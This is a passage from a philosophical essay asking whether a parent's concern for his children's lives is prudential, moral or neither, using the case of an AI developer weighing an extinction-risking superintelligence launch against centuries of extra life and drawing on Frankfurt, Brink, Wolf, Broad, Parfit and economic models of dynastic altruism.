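Jennifer Whiting, in a 2025 essay in *The Monist*, argues that Frankfurt has to choose between two readings of identification. Identification may mean that the boundary between two people really shifts, so that one becomes part of the other, but it is implausible that all love requires this. Or it may mean only that a person who loves is disposed to count the other's interests among his own. People have that disposition towards their dogs and their local teams simply because they are attached to them. On this weaker, more believable reading, Frankfurt has described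 how a loving parent makes decisions, but he has not shown that a parent who dies with his children is any worse off than one who dies alone.

Frankfurt's lecture asks why people treat their own survival as a reason for action. He thinks natural selection has made them love living, and that this love gives them the reason, rather than any great value they have noticed in their lives. Frankfurt's own children are precious to him in the same way, because he loves them, and he says he loved them before he knew much about them. If Frankfurt is right, a gambler who counts his own years and ignores his children's cannot say that his own have a firmer basis, since both matter to him because of what he loves. This supports including the children among the gambler's reasons, but it leaves open whether those reasons are prudential.

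Frankfurt also thought that people who act against their deepest loves damage themselves. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia for his army. Frankfurt says that Agamemnon betrays himself whichever love he gives up, and that in a sense the man he had been no longer exists. This harm does not distinguish the two test cases, because the parent chooses nothing in either. Someone who knowingly stakes his children's lives for his own benefit could suffer it, and he would suffer it when he made the choice, even if the gamble then succeeded. A parent who sincerely believed that the launch was also his children's best chance would not have betrayed himself.

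Brink begins by asking why prudence gives people reason to save for their own old age. He answers that the older person is psychologically continuous with the younger one, since the older person's beliefs, aims and character come largely from the younger one's through memory, reflection and the carrying out of plans. Philosophers test this idea by imagining that one person divides into two, each with all of the original's memories and intentions. The original cannot be identical with both, yet he would seem to have the usual kind of reason to care what happens to each. Brink infers that continuity justifies prudential concern even without identity. People who live together also shape each other's beliefs, aims and character, so each person's good includes the others' good, though to a smaller degree, because the links between two people are normally fewer than those within one life.

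On this view, it is clearly worse for a parent to die with his children than to die and leave them living. Children who outlive him carry on part of what made his own future matter to him. If they die too, nobody does, leaving aside anyone else he has influenced. Brink also has a better answer than most to the objection that the dead cannot be harmed, because the surviving children can enjoy their good, which is an extension of his.

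But each child then counts in proportion to how much of the parent's mind she has taken on. A newborn has taken on almost nothing, so her death would add almost nothing to her mother's loss, whereas the death of a 30-year-old son who thinks just like his father would add a great deal to his father's. A popular teacher might have a larger stake in her thousands of former pupils than in her baby. A cruel father may shape his daughter more deeply than a kind one would, but it would be perverse to say that this gives him a larger share in her happiness. Brink could reply that only some kinds of influence count, such as those that work through conversation and shared plans. That would answer the objection about the cruel father, but the newborn would still count for almost nothing.

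### One seat in the lifeboat

Suppose a ship is sinking and the lifeboat has one seat left. A father with 40 years left to live and a daughter with 70 both need it. If her interests are literally his, her kin weight is 1. Leaving grief aside, he loses 40 years by giving her the seat and 70 by taking it, so he does 30 years better for himself by drowning. Hardly anyone would describe the scene that way, because it involves two people, and the one left without a seat loses everything.

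Someone who thinks that love joins people's interests can answer that one person's interests often conflict too. A woman may have to choose between her career and her health, though both are part of her own good. The lifeboat case therefore shows only that the father's and daughter's interests are not identical. Her good could still be a part of his that conflicts with other parts. The reply is fair, but the comparison is imperfect, because the woman who gives up her career will be there to enjoy her health, whereas the father will not live any of his daughter's 70 years. Brink would say that something of him lives them, but it is a small part of what he gives up.

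People who talk about identifying with others rarely mean that they can't tell themselves apart from them. Badhwar discusses a man who rescued Jews from the Nazis and later said that one should treat everyone, even evil Nazis, "as though it is you". She doubts that he identified with the Nazis as he did with their victims, because if he had, he could not have been aware of himself as a separate, responsible person. She thinks he was reflecting on a Christian teaching rather than reporting how he felt at the time.

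Parents who lose track of the difference between their own good and their child's can do harm. Whiting imagines a stockbroker whose teenage daughter wants to be a philosopher, though he would benefit if she stayed at home to help care for her brother. To love her well, he has to set aside what he wants for her and find out what she wants for herself. The same applies to a man who accepts a risk of extinction and assumes that his daughter would accept it too if he asked her.

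The philosopher Alan Soble objects that if two people's interests merge, neither can be selfish towards the other or make a sacrifice for the other. This is Overvold's problem, with merged interests in place of desires. Marilyn Friedman replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people who love each other form something like a federation, acting together for many purposes but remaining separate agents with their own lives. Her reply makes room for sacrifice but gives up most of what the gambler's critics wanted from the union, because harm to one member of a federation is not itself harm to the others, even when they have every reason to help.

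Whiting's main example of a parent who is not acting for herself is Sethe, the mother in Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*. While escaping from slavery, pregnant and exhausted, Sethe thinks she is about to die, which does not seem so bad to her because she would not have to take another step. But she cannot bear the thought of her unborn child living on for an hour or a day inside her dead body. She regards the two deaths differently, although they would come almost together. She minds about the child, and nothing in the scene requires us to say, as a supporter of union could, that she is merely comparing two parts of her own loss.

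### The good of raising a child

Family life might be good for parents even if their own good does not merge with their child's. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend this idea in *Family Values* (2014), as part of their case for letting parents bring up children at all. They appeal to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* calls familial relationship goods, which people gain from an adequate parent–child relationship. Brighouse and Swift argue that for many adults this relationship contributes something to their lives that no friendship or marriage could replace. A young child depends on her parents, did not choose them and cannot leave, and she loves and trusts them without calculation. They are responsible for how her life goes now and for whether she becomes an adult who can run her own. They have to act as trustees, for her benefit, but having this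 role is also good for them.

This good makes no difference in the test pair. The parent's relationship with his children ends when he dies, whether or not they die too. The years he would have had with them are among the years he loses anyway, so *L* already includes them. On Brighouse and Swift's account, parents have a strong self-interested reason to have a family and to stay alive for it, but no further self-interested reason to want the family to outlive them.

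Love may also benefit the parent by giving him something to live for. Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, argues that people who care only about themselves have few goals that make their survival worth pursuing, so even a self-regarding person has reason to start caring about others. This works only if he comes to care about them for their own sake. Schmidtz compares him to someone who starts eating vegetables because he is worried about his health and comes to eat them because he likes them. This benefit, too, is the same in both test cases, since the parent has had the love all his life. Oddly, though, a man could have good self-interested reason to become a loving father, and then, as a loving father, might refuse a gamble that would be justified by self-interest alone.

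The two cases can still differ in whether the parent succeeds. The defence of Pitcher relied on a mother's desires to explain why it is bad for her to die with her children before she has finished raising them. Many objective theorists can explain this without her desires, because they count achievement among the things that make a life go well. The aim of raising a child is roughly that she grows up and can manage her own life. If a mother dies when her daughter is five and other people finish raising the girl, the mother began something that succeeded. If the daughter dies too, what the mother began failed, and her life went worse, provided that events at or after her death can affect how well it went.

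This adds less than *kC*, and the amount varies more from parent to parent. A mother whose daughter is 40 has already raised her, and their deaths together would not undo that achievement. For the mother of a five-year-old the loss may be large, but like the failure of Parfit's exile, it does not grow with every year the child had ahead of her. The loss also depends on what the parent did, so a father who left the upbringing to others has less of an achievement to lose, even if his children have just as many years ahead of them.

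In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguished self-interest from well-being in a way that fits this kind of loss well. In his usage, a person's self-interest consists largely of things like health, comfort and a long life. Well-being is broader and depends on how far people succeed in worthwhile goals, including their commitments to others. A doctor who ruins her health fighting an epidemic has damaged her self-interest, but her life may have gone better for it. As with Kagan's distinction, the child's death in the shared case does no further harm to the parent's self-interest, but it may greatly reduce his well-being if bringing her up was among his chief goals.

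If the gambler meant only self-interest in Raz's sense, he must leave out more than his children. He can count the health and comfort that extra centuries would bring him, but not the books he would write or the science he would do. If he counts those achievements too, he is counting his well-being, and he needs some other reason to count his work but not his children.

The parent's loss might also lie in a loss to the family itself. Aristotle says that children are a good common to both parents and hold them together, and a family can do well or badly in ways that are hard to divide among its members, as when it keeps up a language or a farm over generations. Margaret Gilbert argues that groups can be subjects in their own right, while others, such as Michael Bratman, are more cautious and treat talk of a group's intentions as metaphor. If Gilbert is right, and if a group of this kind can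 also have a well-being, then separate death damages the family and shared death may end it. But the added loss is the family's, and to make it the parent's we would have to show that members share in whatever happens to their group, even after they die. A soldier's death on the first day of a war is not obviously worse for him if his country goes on to lose.

### Estranged children and the size of the share

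If children count because of love or family life, a child who has broken with her parents may not count at all. Roger Scruton writes that romantic love exists only once two people have overcome all distinction between their interests. A son who has not spoken to his father for ten years would fail any such test, and little remains of the relationship that Brighouse and Swift value. Yet many parents in this position would be horrified to hear that their son's death was no concern of theirs.

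On other versions of this view, the child's good remains part of the parent's own. Aristotle observes that some mothers give up their children for others to raise and go on loving them, content to see them do well, although the children do not know who their mothers are. He also says that friends who have quarrelled may still want each other to live, while avoiding each other. Frankfurt suspected that he would go on loving his children even if they turned out to be "ferociously wicked". The mother of one of the two Columbine High School killers told the writer Andrew Solomon, as The Philosophers' Magazine reports, that the world would have been better off if her son had never been born, but that she would not have been. By contrast, the father of Adam Lanza, who committed a mass murder at an elementary school, wished that his son had never been born.

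Which children count toward a parent's own good therefore depends on the theory. On Frankfurt's view, an estranged son counts for as long as his father loves him. On Aristotle's, he counts because his father made him, even if the love has gone. On Brink's, he counts to the extent that his father's influence on him lasts. If an account of self-interest leaves out a child whom the parent never loved or raised, that may not be a serious fault, since the parent may still have other reasons not to put the child's life at risk.

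None of these philosophers says how large the child's share is, though Aristotle makes the bond between relatives weaker as their common ancestor becomes more distant, and Brink makes it a matter of degree. One can reply that nobody knows how many years of good health a close friendship is worth either, yet people are right to think that friendships make their lives better. That is enough to show that the share need not be zero, but the gambler's calculation requires a number. If dying to save one's children is to count as a sacrifice, that number must stay below a limit, which shrinks as families grow. The limit was about 0.29 for a father of two. A father with 40 years left and six children with 70 years each would be slightly better off dying to save them even at a kin weight of 0.1.

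A defender could give less weight to each additional child, as a tenth friend may add less to a life than the first did. But then the death of an only child would be a greater loss to the parents than the death of one of six children, and parents of large families are unlikely to agree.

Asking parents would not settle the number either, because the weight a mother gives her daughter's years when making decisions may not reflect how much those years benefit the mother herself.

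## Whether a parent's reasons are moral, or neither moral nor prudential

If most parents count their children's years of life for the children's sake, the gambler's total of his own gains and losses can be correct but still be the wrong basis for his decision. Philosophers who accept this disagree about whether the parents' reason is moral.

### Reasons of love

Philosophers usually explain what people do by self-interest or by something higher, such as duty. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that this leaves out many of the reasons that matter most in people's lives. One of her examples is staying up all night to sew her daughter's Halloween costume so that the butterfly's wings will stand out at a good angle. She does it out of love, and her daughter's good gives her a reason to do it. She badly wants to sleep, and she doesn't believe that staying up is better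 for her, that she has a duty to do it, or that it is the best thing she could do for the world.

Reasons of this kind easily explain why parents prefer separate death to shared death. The parent wants his daughter to live because living is good for her. This explanation doesn't require that events can harm the dead, because her death harms her, and she is alive until it happens. The limit of about 0.29 on a father's kin weight doesn't apply either, because it concerned only his own good. He can give his children's years as much weight as his own, or more, and still make a sacrifice when he dies to save them.

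Wolf does not think every reason of love is a good one. A parent may be wrong about what is good for a child, and people can love something far more than it deserves. She defends acting for the sake of things worth loving, and she thinks that doing so is what gives a life meaning. Although Wolf counts meaning as one ingredient of a good life, a parent's reasons for acting need not depend on the parent's own good. In one of her examples, a woman adopts a child with severe disabilities, and her life becomes both more meaningful and harder. Wolf says there may be no answer to whether the woman is better off, and the woman may not care, because she has other reasons to be glad she adopted the child.

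Bernard Williams gave such attachments a more basic role. Most desires depend on the assumption that a person will be alive. A man wants a good dentist, for example, only if he expects to go on having teeth. Williams called a desire categorical if it does not depend on that assumption and can itself give someone a reason to go on living. He called the deepest of these ground projects. As *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains, a ground project propels a person into the future and may conflict radically with morality, but it need not be selfish and may even require self-sacrifice. For many parents, bringing up their children is surely such a project.

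If so, the gambler calculates in the wrong order when he first works out what 1,400 more years would be worth to him and then asks whether to add anything for his children. A father whose children are his reason for going on living cannot value the years separately from them. Wolf cites Albert Camus's remark that what is worth living for is also worth dying for, and a man who would die for his daughter has already ranked her life above more years of his own.

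### Whether prudence is a separate kind of reason

Calling a reason "neither moral nor prudential" assumes that prudential reasons exist. Worsnip, in *Eliminating Prudential Reasons*, denies that they do. He agrees with Wolf that parents often act from neither duty nor self-interest. He imagines walking for 20 minutes through howling wind and rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate. Seeing her happy may not make up for the walk, and nobody would say he was obliged to go. Going is reasonable because he aims at her happiness. If he cared more that day about staying dry, it would be reasonable to stay at home. Worsnip concludes that some reasons come from a person's aims, and that people have some freedom to decide how strong these reasons are.

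Worsnip then asks why a person's own well-being should be any different. If there were distinct prudential reasons, people would have to give their own good weight beyond its moral weight, even if they cared more about something else. He finds this hard to believe. I may decide to sacrifice myself, though not you, and a rule that I must favour myself would take away the authority that people ordinarily think I have over my own good. So, he argues, any reason I have to promote my own well-being is either a moral reason or one that comes from my aims.

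Worsnip also argues that if morality and prudence are separate sources of reasons, something must determine how much a nice dinner counts against a donation to charity, and he cannot see what could. He prefers a view on which moral obligations set limits and a person's aims settle everything within them. This argument is less persuasive, because moral theorists face much of the same difficulty when they have to say which obligations set the limits. Worsnip admits that it will not persuade people who think any theory must weigh unlike things against each other.

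The main objection to Worsnip's view is that some people seem to make a mistake when they neglect themselves, even if they wrong nobody. For example, a young man might ignore a treatable illness because he can't be bothered to see a doctor. Worsnip can reply that the young man owes something to his future self. Worsnip says the same about a 20-year-old who cares only about present pleasure and risks a life she will later want, when she hopes to see her grandchildren grow up. That reply may work, but it turns ordinary imprudence into a moral failing, and most people would say more simply that the young man is harming himself.

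If Worsnip is right, there are still reasons of love, since he only denies that prudence is a separate category to contrast them with. But his view undermines the gambler's position. The gambler thinks that his own years count automatically, as a matter of self-interest, while his daughter's count only if he chooses to include them. On Worsnip's view, apart from any moral weight, the gambler's own years also count only because he cares about them. Frankfurt's remarks about love and survival suggested the same. If Worsnip is wrong, the gambler still has to explain why he may give extra weight to his own well-being but not to his daughter's. Worsnip calls this asymmetry an "ugly consequence" of accepting prudential reasons while rejecting reasons that come from people's aims.

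On Wolf's account, a man who doesn't love his daughter has no reason of love to consider her, and on Worsnip's he has no aim that would supply a reason. If he is wrong to leave her out, it must be because he owes her something.

### What parents owe their own children

Part of the disagreement over whether parental reasons are moral is about the word "moral". Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, distinguishes a broad sense of "morality", meaning whatever a person has most reason to do, from narrower senses that contrast it with prudence or etiquette. In the broad sense, sewing the costume is moral if it is what Wolf has most reason to do. The dispute that matters here is about morality in the narrower senses, particularly what parents owe their children.

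The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines special obligations as those that people owe to some others but not to everyone. In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called the common-sense view of them "self-referential altruism". The view is altruistic because it asks people to make sacrifices for others, and self-referential because the people they must help most are those related to them in particular ways. Broad pictured each person at the centre of concentric circles. Parents and children are in the innermost circle, and the outermost contains people and animals to whom a person owes only common humanity.

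The phrase would also suit Wolf's reasons of love, which likewise depend on whose child it is. But Broad was describing duties, and he thought that common sense makes them heavy. A parent should be ready to give up considerable well-being of his own for a quite moderate gain in his child's. In the test pair, this means a kin weight above 1. Hardly anyone would say that a year of a daughter's life benefits her father more than a year of his own, so if common sense is right about the duty, the duty cannot come from self-interest. Broad also thought that common sense recognises almost no duty to make oneself happy. On this view, a father who takes the gamble for his own pleasure and leaves his daughter out of the reckoning neglects a strong duty in order to pursue something he has almost no duty to pursue.

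Philosophers disagree about why parents have these duties. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* uses an example from the philosopher Simon Keller to contrast three answers. Two houses are on fire, one with your parents inside and the other with two strangers, and you can reach only one. You might say you should save your parents because "they are *my* parents", which fits Williams's emphasis on a person's own projects. You might instead say "they are my *parents*", which appeals to the relationship, or "they are Mike and Jean", which appeals to them as individuals.

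Niko Kolodny defends the appeal to relationships. He thinks a parent has reason to see that both the child and the relationship fare well, and to feel joy or grief depending on how they fare. An unrelated adult has no such reason to favour that child. Kolodny appeals to shared history to explain why some relationships justify favouring someone and others do not. That seems right for a 15-year-old daughter, but shared history alone cannot explain what parents owe a baby on the day she is born.

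Keller thinks a parent's reason is the child herself. Other children may be worth just as much, but her parents are well placed to see her value, and their special attention is good for her in a way a stranger's would not be. This is closer to how parents think, since a mother running into a burning house is presumably thinking about her daughter, not their relationship. But the account works less well for rescue, because a child carried out of a fire by a stranger is just as safe, while a bedtime story from a stranger is a poor substitute for one from her father. Protection from extinction is more like rescue. Keller's account therefore gives a gambler strong reason to protect his daughter, but it also makes it hard for him to ignore other children, who have the same value even if he doesn't notice it.

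### The demand for an impartial licence

Many impartialists reject this approach. Henry Sidgwick, as Broad presents him, held that a person needs a positive justification for confining his efforts to his family, and that the only acceptable one is that he will produce more good in total that way. Broad calls this view neutralism and explains how a neutralist could accept most ordinary parenting. People know little about the needs of strangers, have limited power to help them, and feel less for them than for their own families. Children as a whole will therefore probably do best if most adults look after their own.

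This argument permits a father, on impartial grounds, to cook for his own children before anyone else's, but it does not obviously extend to a decision about extinction. A developer may know better than anyone what his daughter likes for breakfast, but he has no special knowledge of how to protect her from a danger that threatens every child equally, and he cannot expose her to it without exposing the rest. If the permission depends on his doing more good by concentrating on his own family, it does not apply to that decision.

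Defenders of partiality can deny that it needs any further justification. On the common-sense view that Broad describes, the relationship itself is the ultimate ground of the duty. Hooker also mentions a conception of morality on which the priority of family and friends is basic and not derived from any principle of impartial concern. Neutralists then have to explain why so many people hold a view that neutralists consider false. Broad (1971) suggests an explanation for them in *Self and others*. A society whose members made sacrifices for it would tend to defeat both a society of egoists and one whose members were equally ready to sacrifice themselves for their enemies. After a long period of conflict, most surviving societies would teach people to be generous within limits and to disapprove of generosity beyond them.

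Broad rightly claims only that this would stop common sense from being a conclusive objection to neutralism. If people would believe in special duties whether or not such duties existed, their belief is weaker evidence for them, but the history gives no independent reason to think neutralism is true. In an earlier version of the argument, written during the Second World War, Broad also named Germany as the society that best combined self-sacrifice within the group with a refusal to extend it beyond the group. Success in conflict clearly does not show which duties are genuine.

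Even people who reject neutralism usually accept some limit on partiality. O'Brien (2022), in *Children, Partiality, and Equality*, describes parents' freedom to favour their own children as apparently a fixed point of common-sense morality, but says it is not obvious how to reconcile it with principles of justice that seem to require impartial concern. Samuel Scheffler has pressed a related complaint on behalf of outsiders. People in close relationships already enjoy the relationships, and special duties also strengthen their claims to one another's help while weakening everyone else's. If a child's father runs an AI company, someone who cares about her decides what it launches, which is not true for most children.

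### The neighbour's child

Suppose a father ignores his daughter when he weighs the risk of extinction against centuries of extra life for himself. If he had reason to count her only because her good is part of his own, he has merely misjudged his interest, and his gains can compensate him for his losses. If he owed it to her to count her, he has wronged her, and no gain to him can compensate her for a risk he had no right to impose.

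People whom a parent does not love also have moral claims on him. Hooker concludes that it is in a person's interest to have benevolent concern for only a fairly small number of others, so even a generous account of extended self-interest will leave out most of the world's children. Neither those children nor their parents agreed to the risk.

Suppose a developer has an eight-year-old daughter. He thinks that a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise she will live for centuries. He would take this bet for himself and, after careful thought, for her. Another eight-year-old girl lives next door, and her mother would refuse a 10% chance of her daughter's death whatever the reward. If he launches, he takes the bet for both girls.

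Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery. A father can consent to a dangerous operation that his young daughter needs. But a surgeon can't operate on the girl next door just because he would accept the same operation for his own child, even if it would give both girls the same chances. Similarly, the neighbour's daughter may gain as many expected years from the launch as the developer's daughter does, but the developer has no authority to accept the risk for her.

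He also cannot get that authority by pointing to his own daughter. If he says that the launch is good for him and his family, he gives the mother next door no reason to accept it. If he says that he is acting out of love, she may sympathise. Wolf observes that people tend to judge a lie told to protect a loved one less harshly than one told to protect oneself. But the mother loves her own daughter too, and that gives her as strong a reason to stop him as his love gives him to go ahead.

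Wolf also limits what love can excuse. She thinks a woman might reasonably find it hard to decide whether to break the law to save her daughter's life, but not whether to break it to get her into an elite private school. A developer whose daughter is dying of a disease that only superintelligence could cure in time is more like the woman in the first case. If his daughter is healthy and would gain extra centuries, his situation is closer to the second, though the benefit is far larger. Wolf does not say that the woman endangers anyone else's child in either case, and if saving one girl meant a serious risk of killing another, many people would think it wrong even for a desperate parent.

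A duty to his daughter would not settle the matter either. Broad explains that if a person's duty to his daughter is more urgent than his duties to others, he may secure a certain minimum for her before he considers anyone else. Once she has that minimum, he has to consider the girl next door. A healthy child with 70 years ahead of her has probably reached it. Broad's circles are also about how much people should help one another, and they don't make it acceptable to harm someone in an outer circle. Schmidtz distinguishes concern, which is caring how life treats people, from respect, which is caring how we ourselves treat them and limiting our actions accordingly. Someone can have plenty of concern and still be ruthless. The developer may be so concerned for his own daughter that he fails to respect his neighbour's.

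The developer's best reply is that people will also die if he waits. Across the street there may be a boy with a fatal illness whose parents want the launch as soon as possible. Whatever the developer does, some parents will not have agreed to it, which is a good reason to reject a rule that every parent must consent. But it doesn't follow that his own family's preference should settle the matter. He would need either a fair procedure or reasons that apply to all the children alike. If he could show that launching now gave nearly every living child the best chance of a long life, he would have a serious case that didn't depend on his own daughter.

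### When every parent puts their own children first

Parental partiality can also fail by its own standards. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes parents who cannot communicate and must each choose between benefiting their own child and giving another parent's child a greater benefit. Suppose there are two parents, and each can give 10 extra years of life to his own child or 15 to the other's. Each parent's child will live 10 years longer if he helps her than if he doesn't, whatever the other parent does. But if both parents help their own child, each child gets only 10 extra years, when both could have had 15. This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if neither had, except that here nobody is acting selfishly.

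When all parents do what is best for their own children, they can make things worse for all those children, because each parent has a different aim. Neutralists share one aim, the greatest good overall, so they cannot jointly defeat it if they all succeed in doing what best serves it. Parfit argues that the problem is much more damaging to a morality than to a theory of self-interest. A theory of self-interest concerns what is rational for each person, and it doesn't imply that everyone will do well if everyone follows it. But a morality is for people to follow together, so if parents have duties to do what is best for their own children, and fulfilling them has this result, something is wrong with the duties as stated.

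Parfit therefore proposes that in such cases parents should ideally all do what is better for all of their children, and that each parent ought to do so if he has good reason to believe that enough others will. The revision keeps the special concern for one's own children but changes what it requires.

The same structure can appear in a gamble with extinction. Suppose ten parents each have one sick child and control a separate AI project. A parent who launches early raises his own child's chance of survival by 3 percentage points, because the system will help him find a treatment for her particular illness. Each early launch also adds 1 point to the risk that all ten children die. Launching early therefore gives his own child a net gain of about 2 points, whatever the other parents do. But if all ten launch early, each child gains 3 points and loses about 10, which leaves each roughly 7 points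 worse off, even though each parent did what was best for his own child.

A parent who appeals to his family's interests has to allow other parents the same appeal. In this example, the appeal supports a binding agreement that restrains all ten parents, because that would serve each of their children best. Competing laboratories could be in a similar position if each launch adds to a shared danger. But if early launches added so little risk that all the children gained when everyone launched, no parent would have reason to want such an agreement for his own child's sake.

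What one parent should do is harder to say when no agreement exists and the other nine are going to launch anyway. If he held back, his daughter would have 2 points fewer, and Parfit's revised rule would not require him to, because too few of the others will hold back. But if he launches, he gains 2 points for her by taking a total of 9 from the other children, one from each. Whether he may do that depends on what he owes to the children of people who are taking points from his daughter.

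## Which descendants count: living children, hoped-for grandchildren and later generations

A developer who worries about extinction will often think both of his eight-year-old daughter and of the children she may one day have. But only his daughter has a life to lose and a relationship with him, because the grandchildren have not been conceived.

On a person-affecting view, extinction does not harm that grandchild, because she would never exist to be harmed. The EA Forum's *Person-affecting views* describes two versions that Parfit distinguished. On the narrow version, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for people who exist in it, which rules the grandchild out. On the wide version, an outcome can also be bad because people in some other attainable outcome would have benefited more. Someone who accepts the wide version and thinks that a good life benefits the person who gets it can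 regret the grandchild's absence for the grandchild's sake. Neither version settles whether her absence is bad for her grandfather, since the world could be worse without her even if he is no worse off.

It is also unclear which grandchild he would be missing. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, and a moment's delay can change which sperm fertilizes the egg. As *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out, almost any action soon changes who is born afterwards. The philosopher Michael Plant concludes that if only people who will exist regardless of our choice matter, then the well-being of future beings, roughly speaking, does not count. A superintelligence launched in March would lead to different grandchildren from one launched in June, even if both launches went perfectly. So nobody can delay a launch for the sake of a particular unconceived grandchild, because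 the delay would replace her with someone else.

### What a would-be grandparent stands to lose

A parent could lose a particular grandchild, the prospect of being a grandparent, or the continuation of a family line.

A grandchild who is already alive belongs in the same category as living children. She has years to lose and her grandfather loves her, so any account that counts a child's death as a loss to the parent can also count her death as a loss to him, though Aristotle and Brink would probably give it less weight. Bostrom also separates living descendants from possible ones. He notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower timetable than their own prospects would justify, and he lists preferences about possible future generations separately. No account can count a particular grandchild who hasn't been conceived. Frankfurt's lover takes on the interests of the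 person he loves, and an unconceived grandchild has no interests. On a desire theory, the grandfather can want to have a grandchild, but he can't want a particular one who hasn't been conceived.

The prospect of being a grandparent is more clearly part of his own good. A man of 60 whose daughter plans to have children may be looking forward to holding the baby and teaching her to swim. A hedonist counts the pleasure he would get. Overvold counts the desire, because the man can't hold a baby unless he exists. But he loses all this whether his death is separate or shared, so *L* already includes it. If his daughter has a baby after he dies, he does become a grandfather, but only his relation to someone else has changed, as Confucius's relation to Parfit did when Parfit cut his cheek on the planet where Confucius had lived.

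Whether the family line continues does differ between the two cases, and the accounts disagree about whether that counts. A hedonist gives it no weight, since the dead man experiences nothing either way. Overvold excludes the desire for it, because a family can go on without any particular ancestor. On the Success Theory, it counts only if the man has made it part of his life's work, as a farmer might by spending 40 years building up a farm to hand on. Feinberg's test gives a similar result. A man can help bring about grandchildren, for instance by helping his daughter buy a house, but he can hardly have a stake in a tenth generation, because he has almost no influence over whether there is one. On an unrestricted desire theory, the more he wants the line to continue, the more it counts, if events after his death can count at all. If the good is the achievement of raising a child, he needs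 no grandchildren, since he has succeeded once his daughter can run her own life. Brink can count the line because the daughter may pass on some of what she took from her father, though a teacher's pupils can also pass on what they took from the teacher.

If the end of the family line harms a parent, then a daughter who decides not to have children may harm her father, perhaps a great deal, because her decision can end the line as surely as extinction would. It seems more natural to say that he is disappointed but has lost nothing that was his, though one could consistently hold that she harms him without wronging him, because the decision is hers. Extinction differs from her decision mainly in that it harms her, and that harm is already included in the reckoning.

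### Dynastic altruism

Economists have a simple way to extend a parent's concern down the generations. Becker and Barro (1988), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, supposed that parents value their children's utility, which in turn includes the utility of the grandchildren, and so on. With *v*₀ for what the parent gets from his own life, *n* for the number of children, *a* for his altruism towards each of them and *U*₁ for each child's utility, the parent's utility is

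*U*₀ = *v*₀ + *an* × *U*₁.

Each child's utility has the same form. Heckman (2020) explains that substituting for it again and again gives a single sum for the whole dynasty, in which the altruism per child also sets the discount rate between generations. If *a* and *n* stay the same throughout, the sum is

*U*₀ = *v*₀ + (*an*)*v*₁ + (*an*)²*v*₂ + (*an*)³*v*₃ + …

The weight on one descendant in generation *g* is therefore *a* to the power *g*. With two children per person, the weights for a moderately altruistic parent (*a* = 0.5) and a very altruistic one (*a* = 0.9) are as follows.

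| Generation | Each descendant, *a* = 0.5 | All together, *a* = 0.5 | Each descendant, *a* = 0.9 | All together, *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (children) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 (grandchildren) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.59 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.35 | 357 |

The growing number of descendants offsets the falling weight on each one exactly when *an* equals 1, and more than offsets it when *an* is greater. In the full model, altruism per child also falls as the family grows: *a* = *αn*^(−*ε*), where *α* is the weight on an only child and *ε* lies between 0 and 1. The number of descendants then has to grow faster to offset the lower weight on each. If *ε* is 0.5, a parent with an *α* of 0.5 gives every generation the same total weight only if everyone has four children, whereas 1.23 children are enough if *α* is 0.9. Economists normally choose values that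 keep *an* below 1, because otherwise the sum over endless generations has no finite total unless later generations get less out of life.

If each person instead has one child and every generation lives equally well, the later terms add up to *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 1 when *a* is 0.5 and 9 when it is 0.9. The very altruistic parent would therefore lose nine times as much from the end of his dynasty as from the loss of his own life. But his living child accounts for only 0.9 of that 9, and people who do not yet exist account for the other 8.1. The formula assigns zero utility to a descendant who never lives and counts a good life as a gain over that, which a narrow person-affecting view does not allow. A gambler who ignores unborn strangers on person-affecting grounds can therefore count only relatives who are already alive, unless he counts later ones only as things he wants for himself.

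Economists still build on this model. Nishiyama (2026), for example, uses a version of it to study how child-related policies affect the number of children people have, how much they give them and how much they spend on their education. But the model fits some families poorly. The parent in it cares about his grandchildren only because his children do, so if his daughter neglects her son, the boy's welfare doesn't count in his grandfather's utility, even though a real grandfather might dote on him. Like Growiec and Prettner's formulas, the model doesn't settle whether the parent's concern is prudential.

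Concern for one's descendants becomes less partial with each generation. If a man and each of his descendants have two children, he has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, but each of them has up to 1,024 ancestors in the man's generation, and he is only one of these. By then his family line will largely have merged with his neighbours', so caring about the tenth generation of his family is nearly the same as caring about whoever is alive in 300 years.

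Some philosophers think that concern should weaken with distance in time. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that our lives would be less authentic and meaningful if we cared as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries. He still thinks it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now. His argument would give a father good reason to care more about his daughter than about her remote descendants, but not to disregard them.

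### Relatedness, and machines as children

The weights for *a* = 0.5 are the same as the fractions of a person's genes that descendants carry on average: a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on. The match is a coincidence. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour a gene for helping relatives when

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely they are related. An organism's inclusive fitness adds up the offspring that result from its own behaviour, including those of its relatives, and weights them by relatedness.

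Inclusive fitness explains why parents might have evolved to love their children, but it measures the spread of genes, not how well anyone's life goes. A sperm donor with 50 children he has never met has done very well by this measure, but his life may be no better for it. An adoptive mother's relatedness to her son is zero. If a woman of 80 loses her childless daughter of 55, her inclusive fitness barely changes, but the death may be the worst thing that ever happened to her. The theory also applies oddly to extinction, because selection favours one version of a gene over another, and when everybody dies, no version gains on its rivals.

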